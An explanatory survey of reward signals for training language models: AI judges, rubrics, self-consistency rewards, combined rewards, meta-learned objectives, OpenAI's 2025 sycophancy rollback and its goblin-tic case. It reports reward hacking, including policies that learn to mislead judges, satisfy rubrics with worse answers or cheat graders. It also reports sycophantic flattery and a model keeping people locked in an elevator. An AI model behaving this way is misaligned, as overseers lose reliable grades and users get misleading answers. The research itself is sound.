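In the simplest version, the judge gives one overall score. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) had judges grade answers from 0 to 9. They averaged the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge assigned to each, which separates answers more finely than a whole number does. Some judges write out an analysis before they score. Researchers often call a judge that produces its verdict as text a *generative reward model*.

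With a rubric, the judge decides whether each criterion holds. If criterion $k$ has weight $w_k$, and $g_k$ is 1 when the judge accepts it and 0 otherwise, the usual reward is

$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, g_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

Suppose a tenant asks how to end a lease. The rubric gives 4 points for the right notice period, 2 for citing the clause, 2 for explaining what happens to the deposit, 1 for saying how to deliver the notice and 1 for advising the tenant to check local law. A reply that gets only the notice period wrong earns 6 of the 10 points, a reward of 0.6, and so does a reply that only gives the right period and cites the clause. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) identifies this as a weakness of weighted sums, because easy criteria can make up for missing a critical one. One alternative is to give credit for a group of criteria only if all of them hold. Under either method, a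 judge that mistakenly accepts the wrong notice period would raise the first reply's reward to 1.

### From constitutions to rubrics

The approach goes back to Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) describes its steps. People first write a list of principles, called the constitution. A model answers potentially harmful requests, a copy of it criticizes each answer against a randomly chosen principle, and the model revises the answer. Engineers train a new model on the revisions. That model then writes pairs of answers, a judge picks the one in each pair that better follows a random principle, and reinforcement learning uses these choices much as RLHF uses human ones.

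In the self-rewarding models of 2024, the model being trained scored or ranked its own answers. Researchers then introduced criteria for individual prompts. *MetaRubric* (2026) credits *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal et al., 2025) with using such criteria to extend reinforcement learning to open-ended tasks. Later projects had models write the rubrics in bulk, and *MetaRubric* revises the criteria during training in response to the policy's mistakes. Over the same period, other researchers trained judges to reason before scoring.

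### The same text, read differently

In the earlier notation, the parameters $\eta$ of such an objective include both the text and the judge's own parameters. People can read only the text. He, Nadeem and colleagues describe GPT-4 controlling an elevator under Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, the first of which forbids harming people or allowing them to come to harm. A passenger told GPT-4 that the city was under lockdown because of a deadly virus. When a couple later insisted on going to the lobby, GPT-4 kept the doors shut with them inside. The First Law's wording permits this interpretation, but few building owners would want it.

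The researchers then had five open models judge ordinary chatbot conversations against 56 rules adapted from Anthropic's constitution. For 20 of the rules, at least one judge disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For a rule about desiring "solely" humanity's benefit, this happened in more than 85% of them. These figures count a conversation even when only one judge dissented, and some rules probably had little bearing on many of the conversations. Still, disagreement generally fell when the researchers told the judges how to interpret a rule, for instance narrowly or broadly, so differences in interpretation accounted for part of it.

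Language models can disagree about whether a reply complies with a written text even when the text is long and detailed. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the whole of OpenAI's published specification for its models' behavior and asked whether replies complied with it. Any two judges agreed about 70% of the time. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.42. Agreement on routine requests is probably higher, because the researchers designed the test requests to put two values in conflict. Still, replacing one judge with another may change the training objective even if the text stays the same.

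### Judges that accept answers without substance

A judge can also respond to features of an answer that are unrelated to its correctness. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, discovered this when a training run collapsed. Their judge, an open model with 72 billion parameters, was given the correct answer and only had to decide whether the policy's answer matched it. The policy's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and stopped containing any solution, yet the judge kept accepting them.

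The researchers then tested a range of judges with ten responses with no content. On a set of factual and common-sense questions, the judge from the failed run accepted them 51% of the time on average. Llama 3 70B accepted 66%, GPT-4o 10% and Claude 4 under 1%. Larger judges were often more vulnerable, and neither asking for reasoning first nor taking a majority of several verdicts was a reliable defense. Retraining judges on 160,000 ordinary examples plus 20,000 empty answers marked as wrong worked much better. The retrained judges accepted almost none of the test responses, which were not among the new examples, and the smaller one still agreed closely with human graders. This fixes a known weakness, but a policy in training may still learn to exploit another.

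Liu and colleagues show that the next problem can be hard to notice. They followed the gold-model design of Gao and colleagues, using a large open model, gpt-oss-120b, as the trusted judge and training smaller judges to reproduce its scores. On a fixed set of answers, reasoning and non-reasoning judges agreed with the trusted judge to a fairly similar degree, but they differed greatly as sources of reward. Policies trained with non-reasoning judges showed the familiar overoptimization, while those trained with reasoning judges earned very high scores from the trusted judge.

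The researchers read these policies' answers and found that the policies had learned a systematic way to mislead judges. The method worked even though the grading instructions included a rule against such attempts, and it also worked on GPT-4.1, which was not used in the training. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, a policy of 8 billion parameters beat Gemini 2.0 Flash in about 90% of creative-writing comparisons and ranked above much stronger models. Neither the trusted judge nor a popular benchmark revealed the problem.

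### Meeting the criteria with a worse answer

A rubric can reward bad answers even when the judge applies it correctly. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) separated this problem from judging errors. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and scientific questions, using either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). Three leading models then regraded the answers on the same rubrics.

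To measure judging errors, the researchers checked every 25 training steps which criteria the policy had just begun to earn credit for, and calculated the share, by weight, that all three reference models rejected. With the weak judge on medical questions, this share rose from 39% to 65% over training, while with the strong judge it stayed between 15% and 21%. In more than a third of the errors, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some of them.

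The strong judge therefore removed most of this problem, but the answers still got worse when judged without the rubrics. The three reference models preferred the trained policy's medical answers to the starting model's on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubrics, but preferred the starting model's answers on 78.4% when they did not. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by about 1 point, while factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.1 and conciseness by 2.9.

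The likely reason is that rubrics leave out many of the ways an answer can mislead, which are far harder to list than what it should include. About 90% of the rubric weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 9% depended on the answer being correct or free of some fault. Even in HealthBench, a medical test with rubrics written by physicians, about three quarters of the weight rewards inclusion. The policy trained with the strong judge kept improving on HealthBench until the end of training, so a second rubric-based test would have missed the decline.

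The evidence for that decline also comes from models. Experts had confirmed that the reference models grade single criteria about as well as people do, but that is weaker evidence about the models' overall preferences, and doctors might mind the longer answers less than the models do. The researchers ran each setting only once and did not test whether changing the balance of criteria would solve the problem.

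Several projects try to make rubrics harder to exploit. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in the rubric's text before training. *Rubric Dropout* leaves out a random selection of criteria at each step, which makes it harder for the policy to adapt to one fixed checklist. It does not add criteria that are missing from the full rubric.

### A model rewarded for agreeing with itself

Some methods derive the reward from the policy's own answers, without a written text or a separate judge. For a mathematical problem without a known answer, the policy can produce many solutions, and each one receives a reward of 1 if its final answer matches the most common answer and 0 otherwise. This is reasonable because answers that a model reaches repeatedly are more often correct. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) applied this reward to Qwen2.5-Math-7B,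 a model specialized in mathematics, with 32 solutions per problem. They trained the model separately on each of three problem sets and measured its accuracy on competition problems from outside those sets.

The policy's peak accuracy was about twice the starting model's. On two of the training sets, it essentially matched the peak accuracy of training on true answers. On the third and hardest, DAPO, which has about 17,400 problems, accuracy peaked after roughly 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed just as the reward jumped. The policy had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. Such a policy is optimal under this objective because identical answers always agree.

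Easier problems delayed the collapse. When the researchers trained on only the third of DAPO that the starting model found easiest, the policy kept improving through three passes over that data and reached accuracy comparable to training on the whole set with true answers. Selecting problems by the size of the majority worked as well as selecting them by the model's true success rate, so the method needs no answer key. It also helped to stop training when accuracy fell on a small set of problems with known answers, or to take the majority answers from the starting model and keep them fixed.

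The basic mechanism is easy to calculate. Suppose a problem has two possible answers, the model gives the correct one with probability $p$, and each vote uses three samples. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, shows that the average push towards the correct answer is proportional to

$$F = p(1-p)(2p-1)$$

At $p = 0.6$ this is 0.048, and at $p = 0.4$ it is −0.048. The model improves on problems it usually gets right and gets worse on those it usually gets wrong. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) proves that rewards based on a model's agreement with itself or its confidence all sharpen its initial preferences in this way. In the paper's experiments, every such method first improved accuracy and later reduced it.

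This account treats problems one at a time, but a model uses the same parameters for all of them. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) compared the parameter changes that majority answers and true answers would produce from the same solutions. In five models, the two changes pointed in the same direction after correction for sampling noise. One training batch contained 76 problems with a wrong majority, and the combined update still raised the expected true reward on 82% of them. The wrong labels mostly pulled in unrelated directions and cancelled out. Flipping 30% of the true labels at random also left the direction unchanged, but flipping the same share by a rule common to all problems changed it. Judges that favor one style of answer on every problem make this more harmful, systematic kind of error.

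Even so, training on true answers finished ahead. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) found that the majority answers became steadily less accurate before performance collapsed, and that hiding the wrong ones stabilized training. Errors that cancel at first may therefore come to share a direction later. Ding's model suggests how. Each problem has a parameter of its own, and all of them share one more, which might represent a preference for a particular number. With $N$ problems, each private parameter receives only $1/N$ of the training signal, while the shared one receives signal from every problem. More problems therefore stay undecided for longer, which gives a chance preference more time to grow. Collapse begins at about

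$$N_c \simeq \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda^2 \ln\left[F_{\max}/F_0\right]}$$

problems, where $\delta$ is the initial size of the shared preference, $\lambda$ the influence of the shared parameter, $F_0$ the starting push and $F_{\max}$ the largest possible one. The push is largest when the model gives its favored answer about 79% of the time. If it starts out more confident than that, the shared preference shrinks instead of growing, whatever the number of problems.

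This fits the finding by He, Zuo and colleagues that training was stable with up to 128 problems and went wrong with 512 or more. It may also explain why problems with large majorities were safer. In Ding's experiments with a small neural network, removing the shared direction prevented collapse entirely. But forecasts based on the network's initial state were no more accurate than always predicting collapse, so engineers can't yet use the formula to work out how many problems are safe.

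*JURY-RL* (2026) still uses a majority vote, but only to propose an answer. Where a formal proof check is possible, that answer earns the reward only if it passes.

### The case for AI judges, and a model to check them

Most open-ended tasks have no formal check, and the arguments for using AI judges are strong. A judge can grade every answer in a training run, including new kinds of answer that earlier human comparisons never covered. It can apply the same instructions to millions of answers, and on narrow questions it can be very accurate. *EvilGenie* (2025), a test of whether models cheat on programming problems, used GPT-5 to detect cheating. On unambiguous problems, GPT-5 wrongly flagged one solution and missed no known case of cheating, although larger software projects are probably harder to judge.

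People can also correct a rubric more easily than a reward model that outputs a single number. If the lease rubric rewards padding, an engineer can add a criterion against it without collecting thousands of new comparisons. Judge models can output explanations with their verdicts, which helped Mahmoud and colleagues sort more than 53,000 judging errors by type.

A judge's explanation is useful only if it is true, and training the judge on its scores alone does not ensure that. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) encountered this problem in *DeepSeekMath-V2* when training a model, called the *verifier*, to grade mathematical proofs. Mathematicians had scored a set of proofs as 1 (complete), 0.5 (minor errors) or 0 (fatally flawed), and the verifier received more reward the closer its scores were to theirs. It could therefore receive full reward for giving a flawed proof the right score, even if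 it had invented the flaws it described.

The remedy was a second model, the *meta-verifier*. Mathematicians graded the verifier's written analyses, and the researchers trained the meta-verifier to predict those grades. It checks whether the reported flaws exist and whether they justify the score. The verifier's reward then became

$$R = R_{\text{format}} \times R_{\text{score}} \times R_{\text{meta}}$$

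so an accurate score with invented reasons earned little. The average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores remained as accurate as before. But the meta-verifier itself supplied the quality ratings, and the verifier had trained to please it. Some of that gain could be overoptimization, which an independent grading by mathematicians would have revealed.

The meta-verifier also made it possible to label new proofs without people. The verifier analyzed each proof many times, and the meta-verifier checked every analysis that reported a flaw. If it confirmed enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score, the proof received that score. If it confirmed no reported flaw, the proof received full marks. The researchers discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts. This process replaced human labeling entirely in the last two rounds of training. Checking a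 reported flaw is easier than finding one, which is a good reason to expect the meta-verifier to help, but how to check the meta-verifier itself remains an open question. Shao and colleagues report that the automatic labels agreed well with experts' judgements, but give no figure.

Human experts graded the final proofs and found that the system had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. They gave it 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90. These grades are good evidence that the proofs were sound, but they do not show how much the meta-verifier contributed, because they cover the whole system, including a search in which each candidate proof went through 64 checks.

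## Combined reward signals and outputs reused in later training

The verifier that graded mathematical proofs earned a product of three rewards, so a very low score on one of them cancelled the others. Developers more often add rewards together. A chatbot's total may combine a score for helpfulness, one for safety and one for how much users seem to like the answer, each with its own weight:

$$R = w_1 r_1 + \dots + w_n r_n$$

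Each $r$ can come from a reward model, a judge or a fixed rule. Engineers can test each one separately and still not know what the sum rewards.

### How a new signal weakens the old ones

Take an invented example. A user asks for an opinion on a weak business plan, and the policy has only two possible answers, one candid and one flattering, which it starts out giving equally often. The main reward model scores the candid answer 1 point higher. The engineers then add a second model, fitted to users' reactions, which scores the flattering answer 3 points higher. If the second model has weight $w$ and the main one $1-w$, the candid answer leads by $(1-w) - 3w = 1 - 4w$ points. With a KL penalty of $\lambda = 0.1$, the earlier formula for the best policy gives these results:

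| Weight on user reactions | Candid answer's lead | Share of candid answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | over 99.9% |
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 99.8% |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 88% |
| 0.3 | −0.2 | 12% |

Both reward models stay the same in every row. An engineer who tried a weight of 0.1 would see almost no harm, yet the policy reverses its behavior before the weight reaches 0.3. If the main model's weight stays at 1, the reversal still happens, but at $w = 1/3$. The new signal outweighs the main model's while its weight is still small because its scores for these two answers are further apart, so the weights alone are a poor guide to how much each signal matters.

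The training method can distort the sum further. In the widely used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the policy writes several answers to a prompt. The trainer subtracts the group's average total reward from each answer's total, then divides by the group's standard deviation. This can hide how much better one answer is than another. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two answers and two pass-or-fail rewards. If one answer passes both tests and the other passes neither, the adjusted scores are 0.71 and −0.71. If the better answer passes only one test and the other still passes neither, the scores are the same. Adjusting each reward separately before adding them makes the gap in the first case twice as large as in the second.

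The researchers also found that when one goal is much easier than another, a policy often concentrates on the easy one however the two are weighted. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's account, describes such a case. A model that searched for information received points for searching a lot, for citations that looked well grounded, for correct formatting and for being right. The points for being right were the hardest to earn. The training score and the accuracy rose together at first, then the score kept rising while accuracy fell. The engineers suspected that a length limit was cutting answers off and doubled it, but the collapse came back. Liu, Dong and colleagues got better results by giving the easy reward only when the hard one had passed a threshold than by raising the weight on the hard goal.

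Meta has measured this kind of interference on real users. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model to predict whether someone would react to a chatbot's message with a heart, which about 0.1% of messages receive. They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter chatbot. All three had weights of 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety, and the weight for hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, the two higher weights raised the rate of hearts by 9.7% and 28%. Helpfulness scores fell by 4% and 16%. The researchers attribute this to the objectives sharing a limited amount of optimization, so that more for one left less for the others. The heart reward did not outweigh the helpfulness reward on the same answers, because each reward had its own set of prompts.

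People often send a heart as a conversation ends, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive one. The word appeared in 0.72% of the baseline version's messages, 2.0% of the middle version's and 2.8% of the last version's. In one conversation, the last version repeatedly said goodbye to a user who was typing gibberish. The cause is unusually clear because the versions differed in a single weight and the pattern was already in the reward model's training data. The heart model predicted hearts well, and its average scores for ten earlier chatbots had a correlation of 0.95 with the hearts users gave. Both the reward model and the live test therefore favored the version that said goodbye most often, and the researchers had to read conversations to find the habit.

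### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

OpenAI had a similar problem with ChatGPT. The service had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the matter. On April 24 and 25, 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Researchers call this tendency to please the user *sycophancy*.

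OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave a fuller account on May 2. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It also believes user feedback probably amplified the shift, because it sometimes favors agreeable answers. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though the company had no evidence of a broad effect.

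Before its release, the update generally did well on offline tests (fixed sets of questions), including those of its behavior. None of the tests used to approve releases measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published specification discourages it and some OpenAI researchers were studying related problems. People also seemed to like the update in A/B tests, which give a new model to a small share of users and compare the results. But those tests relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, much the same kind of evidence as the new reward, so a model trained to win approval was likely to do well on them.

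Expert testers talked to the model at length, and some reported that its behavior "felt" slightly off. They did not name sycophancy, and some worried more about changes in tone and style. OpenAI had to weigh these impressions against the update's good numbers, and it launched the update because users had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision.

By Sunday, April 27, the company could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation), which reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

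OpenAI then changed its review process. Behavioral problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality can now block a launch, even if the evidence is only qualitative and the A/B tests look good. The company also promised tests for sycophancy, more weight for hands-on testing, an optional early trial for some users and public notes on the known limitations of even small updates. It kept user feedback as a reward but said it would weight long-term satisfaction more heavily. A reference note in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) mentions a system card that documents both the rollback and a training reward meant to reduce sycophancy. Such a reward addresses the problem directly, but it adds another term to the sum, so the arithmetic above applies to it too.

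It remains uncertain how much of the sycophancy the thumbs signal caused. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and it gave neither the reward weights nor the results of training without the new signal. Meta's experiment makes the mechanism plausible because it changed only one weight. Other evidence suggests that not all sycophancy can be traced to user approval. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open models after each stage of training, using three measures of sycophancy. After *supervised fine-tuning*, in which a model imitates example answers, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy they would show after preference training. Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

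The two findings are compatible. Yang and colleagues measured how sycophantic models are at each training stage, while OpenAI explained a jump between two versions of a model that had already been through all the stages. The open models also learned directly from pairs of answers rather than from a sum of rewards. But if much of the sycophancy comes from the example answers, it matters who wrote them.

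### Goblins in the training data

OpenAI's example answers come from people and from existing models. If an existing model has picked up a habit from a faulty reward, the next model can learn the habit from its answers. Suppose 1% of a model's answers contain an odd phrase, and reward training triples this to 3%. A successor that imitates those answers starts at 3%, and the same reward could take it to 9%. Removing the reward before training the successor would prevent the second increase, but the successor would still start at 3%.

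OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a real case. In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked OpenAI to include those words in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. These increases did not look especially alarming at the time.

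The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and a second analysis found that most mentions of "goblin" came from Nerdy, one of the personalities users could choose in ChatGPT. Its system prompt asked for playful language. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions, or about 78 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

A playful prompt could explain some of this without any fault in the training, so OpenAI audited the rewards. Using Codex, its coding agent, the company compared the rewards for reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with those for other outputs on the same task. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to score outputs with these words higher in 76.2% of the datasets. Comparing outputs within a task is sensible because a learned reward can have a different zero point for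 every prompt.

The audit shows only an association. Outputs with goblins in them were probably more playful in other ways too, and the reward may have favored the playfulness. The 76.2% figure also doesn't measure how large the advantage was. OpenAI does not describe how it built this reward, but a model probably graded nerdiness, since a fixed rule could hardly have done so. Learned rewards can produce such habits. In a clinical counseling experiment in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), training on a reward model alone raised the share of replies that began with "Okay" from almost none to about 60%.

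The Nerdy reward applied only to answers written under the Nerdy prompt, but goblins also appeared in answers written without it. OpenAI tracked both conditions during training, found that mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in each, and concluded that the habit had transferred. Reusing model outputs in later training then gave the habit a second way to spread. A search of the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 found many examples containing goblins and gremlins. Further work identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics too, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

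In March 2026 OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality. It also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. GPT-5.5 launched without a Nerdy setting, but it still mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did. Employees noticed the habit as soon as they began testing the model in Codex. OpenAI added an instruction to the prompt against mentioning the creatures, which hides the habit without changing the model's parameters.

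OpenAI's account does not separate the effect of transfer during reward training from the effect of reused outputs. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, studied the case by training small open models to mention goblins through imitation. When they trained the models under a line from the Nerdy prompt, the habit mostly stayed there, and the rate of goblin mentions was about 62 percentage points higher than under other prompts. When the training prompt was "You are a helpful assistant", the gap was only 17 points in one model and 10 in another. The researchers propose that a model has a default character that influences its answers under every prompt, and that training under a prompt close to this default changes the model's behavior under all prompts.

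Earlier training also mattered. Teaching the habit under three particular prompts left mentions under other prompts at 0.4%. Some models had first learned the habit with no system prompt, which had already raised mentions under other prompts to 46%. Training these models on the same three prompts raised the figure to 68%. This suggests that the Nerdy reward might have stayed fairly contained in a model without the habit, and that fine-tuning on goblin-filled answers would have made later leaks worse.

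But the goblin experiments used imitation, and reinforcement learning may spread habits more easily. Zhao, Wu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a model on programming problems with a grader that it could fool. The model was trained under a prompt about being an expert programmer. It learned to cheat in 50% of its answers under that prompt, and in 54% under one that told it not to cheat. A penalty for changing the model's answers when it had no system prompt cut cheating to 0.2% or less under every prompt tested and kept most of the accuracy gains. OpenAI's engineers could in principle apply a similar penalty when they train a personality.

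### What outsiders could see

OpenAI recognized the GPT-4o problem within two days of completing the release, but about four months passed between the first count of goblin mentions and the end of the Nerdy personality. The sycophantic update changed a whole service's behavior at once and caused serious harm. The goblin mentions could be charming individually, increased from one model to the next, and did not lower any test score.

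The goblins were easier to search for than sycophancy, though. Anyone with the training records can find the answers that contain a given word and compare their rewards with those of the other answers. No such word marks sycophancy, and a reward that slightly favored overconfident answers would be just as hard to search for. Automated searches for unknown biases need some way to propose candidates other than searching for words.

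Only OpenAI had access to those records. It could sort ChatGPT's traffic by personality, look up the reward for each training output, follow mentions through a training run and search the next model's data before release. Outsiders had only the model's answers and, eventually, OpenAI's published instructions for Codex. Gizmodo's *'Never Talk About Goblins'* reported that these instructions forbade mentioning goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. Readers could infer that the model had a habit of mentioning such creatures, but not that a reward for nerdiness had caused it.

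In *Verbal tics in frontier language models*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed research and public discussion of such habits and concluded that user reports cannot show which training mechanisms behind a company's service cause them. Even careful comparisons over time can mislead, because a developer may replace a model without changing its name, as the Chinese company Xiaomi did in September 2026. Yang and colleagues could trace sycophancy through each stage of training only because the developers of the three models they studied had released intermediate versions and most of the training data.

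Both of OpenAI's explanations therefore come from the company whose training went wrong, and nobody outside it can repeat the analysis. Its admissions that it had no release test for sycophancy and overrode its own testers are credible, because a company gains little by making them. Its causal claims are harder to judge. Yang and colleagues point out that blaming sycophancy on what users prefer draws attention away from developers' own choices of training data, although OpenAI did accept responsibility for how it had interpreted the feedback.

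*'Be Transparent Only If Asked'* (Pearl, 2026) reported that in September 2026 OpenAI introduced a framework for reporting misbehavior by its models sooner, whether or not it has explained or fixed the problem. If a similar rule had covered verbal habits in November 2025, the public could have learned of the 175% rise five months before OpenAI published the cause.

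## Meta-learned rewards, loss functions and update rules

Engineers fit a reward model to judgements about outputs. In *meta-learning*, they instead adjust an objective based on how well agents trained on it perform, as measured by a score that people chose. That score can be as simple as the points in a video game, but the resulting objective may look nothing like the score.

### When a different reward works better

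Around 2010, Satinder Singh and colleagues formalized this search as the *optimal reward problem*. It separates the *extrinsic* reward, which represents what the designer cares about, from the *intrinsic* reward, which the agent learns from. For a given agent and environment, the optimal intrinsic reward is the one that leads the agent to collect the most extrinsic reward.

Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018) explain in *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* that another reward can partly make up for an agent's limited memory, computing power and experience. An agent without those limits could train on the extrinsic reward alone. Suppose a delivery robot plans three steps ahead and earns a reward only for handing over a parcel at a door ten steps away. No three-step plan leads to a reward, so the robot has no reason to go one way instead of another. A small reward for every step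 towards the door solves this, although nobody wants the steps for their own sake.

Some added rewards leave the best policy unchanged, such as those that cancel out over a full run. The optimal reward problem also allows rewards that change the best policy. The best policy under the new reward may be worse by the designer's standards, as long as this particular agent, with its limits, does better. A reward that suits one learner may therefore be wrong for a more capable one. For example, a robot that could plan further ahead might step back and forth in front of the door forever, collecting the small reward each time it moved closer.

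### Differentiating through an update

Singh and colleagues found good rewards by trying out many candidates, which is practical only for simple rewards, such as a preference for certain objects. Later methods calculate which way to change the reward. As before, let $\theta$ be the policy's parameters, $\eta$ the parameters of the learned objective $f_\eta$, and $C$ the outer criterion. One inner update with step size $\alpha$ gives new policy parameters

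$$\theta' = \theta + \alpha \nabla_\theta J(\theta; f_\eta)$$

The criterion $C(\theta')$ depends on $\eta$ only through $\theta'$. A small change in $\eta$ shifts $\theta'$, and the shift in $\theta'$ changes $C$. The chain rule multiplies the two effects:

$$\nabla_\eta C = \left(\frac{\partial \theta'}{\partial \eta}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla_{\theta'} C(\theta'), \qquad \frac{\partial \theta'}{\partial \eta} = \alpha \frac{\partial}{\partial \eta} \nabla_\theta J(\theta; f_\eta)$$

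This product is the meta-gradient. Zheng, Oh and Singh derived it for an agent that trains on the game score plus $\lambda$ times a learned reward $r_\eta$. It is easiest to follow for a single action $a$ in situation $s$, with no later consequences:

$$\nabla_\eta C = \alpha\lambda \left[\nabla_{\theta'} C \cdot \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\right] \nabla_\eta r_\eta(s, a)$$

The expression in square brackets is positive if making the action more likely would raise the game score. The outer loop increases the learned reward for the action when the expression is positive and reduces the reward otherwise. The learned reward therefore indicates which actions are worth reinforcing in this agent at this point in its training, not necessarily how good their results are.

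The chain has one factor for each inner update, and the computer has to store or recompute every intermediate version of the agent. A full training run can take many thousands of updates, so engineers usually cut the chain off after a few.

### An example: a target of 6 to reach 3

Suppose the designer wants a single parameter $\theta$ to be 3, so the outer loss is $(\theta - 3)^2/2$. The agent trains on a learned loss, $(\theta - \eta)^2/2$, whose target $\eta$ the outer loop can adjust. $\theta$ starts at 0, the step size is 0.5, and the outer loop allows one inner step.

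The slope of the inner loss is $\theta - \eta$, so one step takes the agent from 0 to $0.5\eta$. The meta-gradient is then

$$\frac{dC}{d\eta} = (0.5\eta - 3) \times 0.5$$

If the designer starts with the true target, $\eta = 3$, the agent reaches only 1.5 after one step, and the meta-gradient is −0.75. Because the outer loop minimizes a loss, it raises $\eta$ until $\eta = 6$, when one step takes the agent to exactly 3.

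The learned objective is completely readable, but anyone who read it would conclude that the designer wanted 6, when the intended target is 3. The learned target depends on where the agent starts and how large its steps are. An agent that started at 3 would already be at the intended target, but this objective would move it to 4.5.

Training for longer than the outer loop allowed also breaks the match:

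| Inner steps | Agent's position | Outer loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4.5 |
| 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.125 |
| 3 | 5.25 | 2.53 |
| Very many | 6 | 4.5 |

The fully trained agent is exactly as far from the goal as the untrained one, even though the inner loss falls at every step. An engineer who watched only the inner loss would think training was going well.

A longer outer horizon brings the learned target closer to the intended one, because this agent can reach any target if it has enough time. If the outer loop allows $k$ steps, it learns $\eta = 3/(1 - 0.5^k)$, which is 4 for two steps, about 3.1 for five and 3.003 for ten. But the delivery robot never learns to plan more than three steps ahead, so the best reward for it would stay different from the designer's no matter how long the outer loop ran.

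### Short-horizon bias

Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization*, studied this mismatch in neural network training. Their outer loop chose the *learning rate*, which sets the size of each training step, to minimize the loss after a fixed number of steps. Even with a horizon of 100 steps, typical of research at the time, it chose learning rates that were too small by several orders of magnitude. The networks did much worse than with a fixed learning rate tuned by hand, and in some cases their progress became very slow.

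The researchers explain the bias with a simple model. The loss is shaped like a bowl, steep in some directions and shallow in others, and random noise disturbs every step. Small steps quickly reduce the random movement in the steep directions, which lowers the loss at once. Large steps make faster progress in the shallow directions, which lowers the loss more in the long run. Suppose a large learning rate removes 1% of the remaining distance in a shallow direction at each step. After 100 steps, 37% of the distance is left, whereas a learning rate one tenth as large would leave 90%. The best plan is to take large steps first and small ones at the end, but an outer loop that checks the loss early chooses small steps from the start.

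The researchers gave the outer loops enough time to optimize their criterion well, so the problem was the criterion, not the search. They expect that any objective learned without correcting for this bias will probably fail when training runs much longer than the outer loop's horizon. They also identify exceptions. If there is no noise, or the bowl is equally steep in all directions, the choice that looks best after one step is also best in the long run. A short horizon is also appropriate when training will be short, as when a model has to adapt to a new task from a few examples.

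A short horizon made the agent overshoot in the worked example, but it made the network move too little in these experiments. The direction of the error depends on the learner and the problem, so engineers can't correct for it with one standard adjustment.

### Learned intrinsic rewards

Zheng, Oh and Singh tested their method on 15 Atari games and several simulated robots. The agents trained on the sum of the ordinary reward and the learned one, while the outer loop adjusted the learned reward to increase the ordinary reward alone. The learned reward improved performance in most tasks. For Atari, the researchers searched over the new method's own settings and reported the best results, which gives it some advantage over the baseline.

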